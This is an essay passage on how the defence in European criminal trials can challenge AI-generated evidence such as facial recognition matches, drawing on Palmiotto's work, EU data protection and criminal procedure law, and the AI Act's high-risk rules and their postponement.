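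A recent American case shows how the burden can fall on a suspect well before trial. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a facial recognition match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued, and in November 2026 a federal judge let the case go ahead, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Someone who had spent that day alone at home might have found it much harder to prove where they were.

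European human rights law allows presumptions of fact or law against the accused if they are proportionate and the defence can rebut them. But in *Nemtsov v. Russia* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights objected to domestic courts placing an extreme and unattainable burden of proof on the defence. A Dutch court could probably presume that a well-tested program works, as long as Tea's lawyer can get the test results and commission a check. Without that access, Tea could rebut the presumption only in theory and would in effect bear the burden of proof.

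European courts increasingly require other evidence, which lightens this burden only if that evidence is independent of the match. An eyewitness picking Tea out of a line-up is weak confirmation if she was put there because of the program's match. The program selected her because she looks like the person in the footage, and an honest witness might easily mistake an innocent lookalike for that person.

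## What EU law gives the defence and what Palmiotto would add

Tea's lawyer needs to find out which program the police used, how strong its match is as evidence, and whether anyone has tested it properly. These needs roughly correspond to secrecy, transparency and reliability, the themes Palmiotto uses to examine EU legislation in her thesis. She doesn't give her conclusions on each theme in the thesis abstract. Her criticisms of particular laws come from the 2020 working paper and the Verfassungsblog post, and some of those laws have since changed.

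### Secrecy

The defence could look for a right to information in data protection law. When the police investigate a crime, they process personal data under the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), a set of EU rules for police and criminal justice authorities. The LED is separate from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most companies and public bodies and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Palmiotto argues that the LED is inadequate for the defence, mainly because of its Articles 11 and 15.

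Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. EU or national law can authorise exceptions with safeguards, such as a right to human intervention. The prohibition doesn't help Tea, because a facial recognition match is evidence, and she is harmed by the decision that someone bases on it. Palmiotto concludes that Article 11 covers software that assesses personal characteristics, such as a suspect's risk of reoffending, but not the much larger category of algorithmic evidence.

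A later judgment weakens this point a little. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. Tea could argue by analogy that the match was an automated decision if the police arrested her because of it alone. The analogy would be much harder to make at trial, where judges weigh the match with the other evidence.

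The LED also gives people a right of access to their data, but it doesn't mention the logic of the processing, and Article 15 allows wide limits. A state can restrict access to avoid prejudicing an investigation or prosecution, or to protect the rights of others. Palmiotto thinks this follows from the LED's purpose, which is to protect privacy. People lose much of their privacy in criminal proceedings, so she wants criminal procedure to protect the defence instead.

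EU criminal procedure law contains a more useful rule. Sachoulidou (2026), in *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law*, explains that Directive 2012/13 gives the defence access to all material evidence in the authorities' possession, whether for or against the accused. The authorities can refuse access if it would seriously threaten another person's life or fundamental rights, or if refusal is strictly necessary to protect an important public interest. A court must make the decision to refuse or be able to review it. But the police can't disclose the company's test results if they never received them.

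The company may also say that the results are a trade secret. The best answer in Palmiotto's work is *eKasa*, a Slovak case about an automated system for detecting tax fraud. As she reports in her Verfassungsblog post, the Slovak Constitutional Court put fundamental rights ahead of trade secrets, so the state could not cite a developer's intellectual property to withhold what people needed to know. The state had to be equally transparent when a third party supplied the technology, and Palmiotto adds that public authorities should secure access when they buy it. If the Dutch police wrote such a condition into their contract, they would have the test results, and Tea's lawyer could request them under Directive 2012/13.

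The EU Court of Justice has since taken a similar but more cautious approach. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that a company relying on trade secrets to withhold information under the GDPR must give that information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see. This ruling doesn't bind the police under the LED, but a criminal court could use the same method.

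### Transparency

*eKasa* is one of the cases that Palmiotto used in January 2023 to argue that national courts had been stricter than the proposed AI Act. None of them was a criminal trial:

- In *eKasa*, the Slovak court required that people know about the existence, scope and impact of an automated assessment, and that authorities assess its effect on human rights.
- In the SyRI case on welfare fraud, the Hague District Court found the system insufficiently "transparent and verifiable".
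- In *AERIUS*, which concerned permits for farms, the Dutch Council of State required authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in a complete, timely and accessible way.
- In *Altomare* and *C.P.*, the cases about teachers, Italy's highest administrative court required "full upstream knowability" of the algorithm. Citizens and judges had to be able to understand it, with an explanation of how the legal rule had become a formula.

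The *AERIUS* requirement would carry over best to a criminal trial. The choices behind Tea's match include the threshold and the database, and a lawyer can question both without understanding the program's internal steps. The Italian requirement fits less well, because a face comparison program doesn't turn a legal rule into a formula.

Palmiotto found the draft Act weaker in several ways. It gave the affected person little information and required the system to be interpretable only to its trained user. It required data to be relevant and error-free but did not mention non-discrimination. It created a public register of high-risk systems but left out those used in law enforcement and migration control. She also warned that EU law takes precedence over national law, so courts would have to follow the Act or refer questions to the EU Court of Justice.

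That last worry seems less serious for criminal trials. The AI Act regulates how companies build AI systems and how organisations use them, but it doesn't set out when a criminal court may admit a match or how much weight to give it. A Dutch court would still have to apply Article 6 ECHR.

The AI Act changed substantially before the EU adopted it in 2024. Palmiotto's *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (2025) traces the choices in that process that raised or lowered the protection of fundamental rights. The final Act partly addresses some of her 2023 criticisms.

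Under Article 49, for example, high-risk systems used in law enforcement must be registered in the EU database. But they go into a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can consult, so the database won't help Tea's lawyer.

Article 86 creates a right to an explanation, which Sachoulidou describes as the Act's only directly enforceable right for individuals. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that has legal effects on someone, or affects them similarly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Tea could perhaps ask the police to explain an arrest based on the match. But the right applies to decisions, so, much like Article 11 of the LED, it doesn't clearly cover a match that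 the prosecution merely submits as evidence.

Article 26 is less prominent but may be more useful. It requires police to record each use of facial recognition on existing footage in the relevant police file. It mentions access for the supervisory authorities but not for the defence. A lawyer could still try to obtain the record under Directive 2012/13, which would make it harder for a facial recognition search to go undisclosed when the prosecution relies on an eyewitness's identification.

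### Reliability

Palmiotto's main example of a missing standard is the European Commission's 2018 proposal on electronic evidence. It would let authorities in one EU country order a service provider in another to produce or preserve data. In Tea's case, the police might use such an order to get information from WhatsApp.

The proposal would let a suspect challenge the legality, necessity and proportionality of the order, but Palmiotto objected that it set no technical standards for collecting the data. A provider's technician might search badly, or its tools might reassemble the records incorrectly, and the defence would have no agreed procedure to check the work against. She called this a chain of "(blind) trust", in which the police rely on the provider and the defence has to rely on both.

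The EU adopted the proposal as Regulation (EU) 2023/1543, which has applied since 18 August 2026. The adopted version improves supervision of the orders. An authority that orders the content of messages or most traffic data generally has to notify an authority in the provider's country, which can object on limited grounds. Suspects can still challenge the order, and courts must respect the rights of the defence when they assess the evidence. But the Regulation doesn't appear to set common forensic standards for extracting the data, so Palmiotto's objection still applies. It mostly concerns computer-derived evidence, though, so it has little to do with the AI systems in the thesis.

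The AI Act deals with those systems more directly. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and meet requirements on accuracy and human oversight. Whether this helps a defendant depends on how the Act classifies the tool:

| Tool | Position in the adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition on recorded footage | High-risk, as remote biometric identification |
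| Software that evaluates the reliability of evidence | High-risk when used by or for the police |
| Software that profiles people during an investigation | High-risk when used by or for the police |
| Crime analytics that search large sets of data | Dropped from the high-risk list |
| Deepfake detectors | Dropped from the high-risk list |

According to Sachoulidou, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, pushed to remove the last two from the list. European police chiefs had argued that many analytical tools only process data the police have already seized, that they spare staff from repetitive work and gruesome material, and that trained officers would check the results. Sachoulidou replies that the output can still be used as evidence in court, and that a tool built to investigate past crimes can later be used to predict new ones.

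The change also means the Act does little to support the standard Palmiotto proposed for deepfake detectors. A lawyer might argue that detectors are still high-risk because they evaluate the reliability of evidence, but the legislators deleted detectors from the list, which counts against this reading.

A company can also conclude that a product in a listed category is not high-risk if the product performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The company must document its reasons, and it can't use this exception for a system that profiles people.

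Compliance with the Act would give Tea's lawyer only limited reassurance, because a program can be accurate on average and still perform badly on a dark, blurry frame from a landfill. The technical documentation might reveal this, but the Act gives regulators access to it, not defendants.

### The rules in late 2026

Most of the Act's protections against unreliable police software do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules on stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and national authorities had not set up their assessment systems in time. The postponed rules include requirements on accuracy and documentation, and the duty to record facial recognition searches.

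Many police forces will have longer than that. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that this transition can also cover further copies of the same model. So a police force could presumably buy a facial recognition program in 2029 and use it for some months without meeting the new requirements, if the company had first sold that model before December 2027 and had not significantly changed its design.

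The Act's right to an explanation and its registration duty have not been postponed. But both apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so Tea probably could not rely on either today.

Most of the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They include a ban, with exceptions, on police use of live facial recognition in public places, but the ban doesn't cover searches of recorded footage. So for now, Tea's lawyer would have to rely mainly on Article 6 ECHR, Directive 2012/13 and Dutch criminal procedure.

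### Palmiotto's reforms

In her thesis abstract, Palmiotto wants EU law, human rights law and national criminal law to work together to guarantee that the defence gets information and experts, but she doesn't say there what each should contribute.

Palmiotto made more specific suggestions earlier. Writing about police malware in 2019, she listed possible remedies: access to the source code and documentation, written answers about how the machine works, questioning of the person who used it, and testimony from the programmers. In 2020 she called for common standards for collecting digital evidence, based on international forensic protocols and translated for the defence. She described these standards as helpful but "not sufficient".

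The thesis does not necessarily propose all of this. The abstract doesn't mention source code, and the 2019 list doesn't include an expert for the defence. Access to an expert may well be the more valuable remedy in an AI case, because Tea's lawyer could receive a thousand pages of documentation and not know which pages mattered.

Sachoulidou proposes one form the EU part of the reform could take. She would extend Directive 2012/13 so that suspects learn whether the authorities used AI and which systems. The defence would also get a record of the system's design and assessment, and meaningful information about how it operates, which an outside expert could examine. Access would not depend on the company's consent, and police secrecy would not automatically justify a refusal. She also links the disclosure of false positive rates to the rule that the accused gets the benefit of any doubt.

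The EU has limited power to pass such a law. It can set minimum rules on defence rights where this helps countries recognise each other's judicial decisions. Palmiotto's 2020 argument for EU action relies on evidence crossing borders, but a Dutch search of a Dutch database involves no cross-border evidence. Sachoulidou points out that the EU has already used this power for directives that also cover purely domestic cases, so the limit probably wouldn't prevent such a law.

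National law would still have to settle who appoints the expert and who pays. The European Court of Human Rights could help by treating the defence's lack of a realistic chance to test a match as a reason to find a trial unfair, as it did with the ByLock data.

### Cost, delay and secrecy

Experts are expensive, and a dispute over software can hold up a trial for months. Palmiotto accepts that delay matters. Her best reply on cost is that when the defence finds an error, the developer can correct it, which improves the tool for everyone. Common standards should also reduce the work the defence has to do in each case. But she gives no estimate of the cost in the working paper or the abstract.

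*Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024), a chapter in a book that Gless co-edited, offers a better answer. It proposes four principles for criminal justice systems:

1. Independent testing of software before anyone uses it as evidence.
2. Access for the defence before trial, including the chance to run the program with different inputs.
3. A right to contest the results, with help from experts.
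4. A competent fact-finder, with a human making the significant decisions.

The second and third principles closely match the reforms in Palmiotto's abstract. The first adds something important. A program usually works in the same way from one case to the next, so one thorough test can serve many trials. Suppose an independent test costs €300,000 and prosecutors use the program in 1,000 cases (both figures are invented). The cost per case is:

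€300,000 ÷ 1,000 = €300

Tea would still need an expert to look at the landfill footage and how the police searched the database, but the expert wouldn't have to evaluate the whole program from scratch.

Early testing also matters because courts may do little for a defendant who discovers a fault. In a case the chapter describes, an expert found 19,500 errors in the code of the Alcotest 7110, an American breath analyser, and thought nine of them could affect the reading. The court admitted the reading anyway, partly because he couldn't say with reasonable certainty that the errors had produced a false result in that case. But it ordered changes to the program for future use, which supports Palmiotto's point about the wider benefit.

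According to the chapter, testing can measure how often DNA software wrongly links someone to a sample, but it may not reveal whether the strength the software assigns to a match is wrong by a factor of ten, because there is no true value to compare it with. In such cases the defence may need the source code and the program's assumptions as well as the test results.

In the chapter, Palmiotto takes a firmer position on trade secrets than the EU Court of Justice. She would not let companies use them to withhold code that is material to a criminal case, since companies can still protect their property through licence fees and civil lawsuits. Independent testers could examine the software confidentially. Defendants can already try the DNA program TrueAllele for a limited time without seeing its source code. This seems a reasonable compromise for many cases, provided the defence can ask for more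 access when testing raises a specific doubt.

Investigative secrecy is a harder problem, because criminals could learn to block police malware if the police had to reveal exactly how it enters a phone. In 2020 Palmiotto asked how courts should balance such interests against a defendant's request for information, but she did not give a general answer.

The risk is probably smaller for most AI-generated evidence. A criminal gains little from learning the size of a police database or how often a program confuses two faces on poor footage. Details of how to defeat the program are more sensitive, and a judge could reasonably let only an independent expert see them. If even that is too risky, the ByLock judgment suggests the court should at least explain why and find another way for the defence to test the result.
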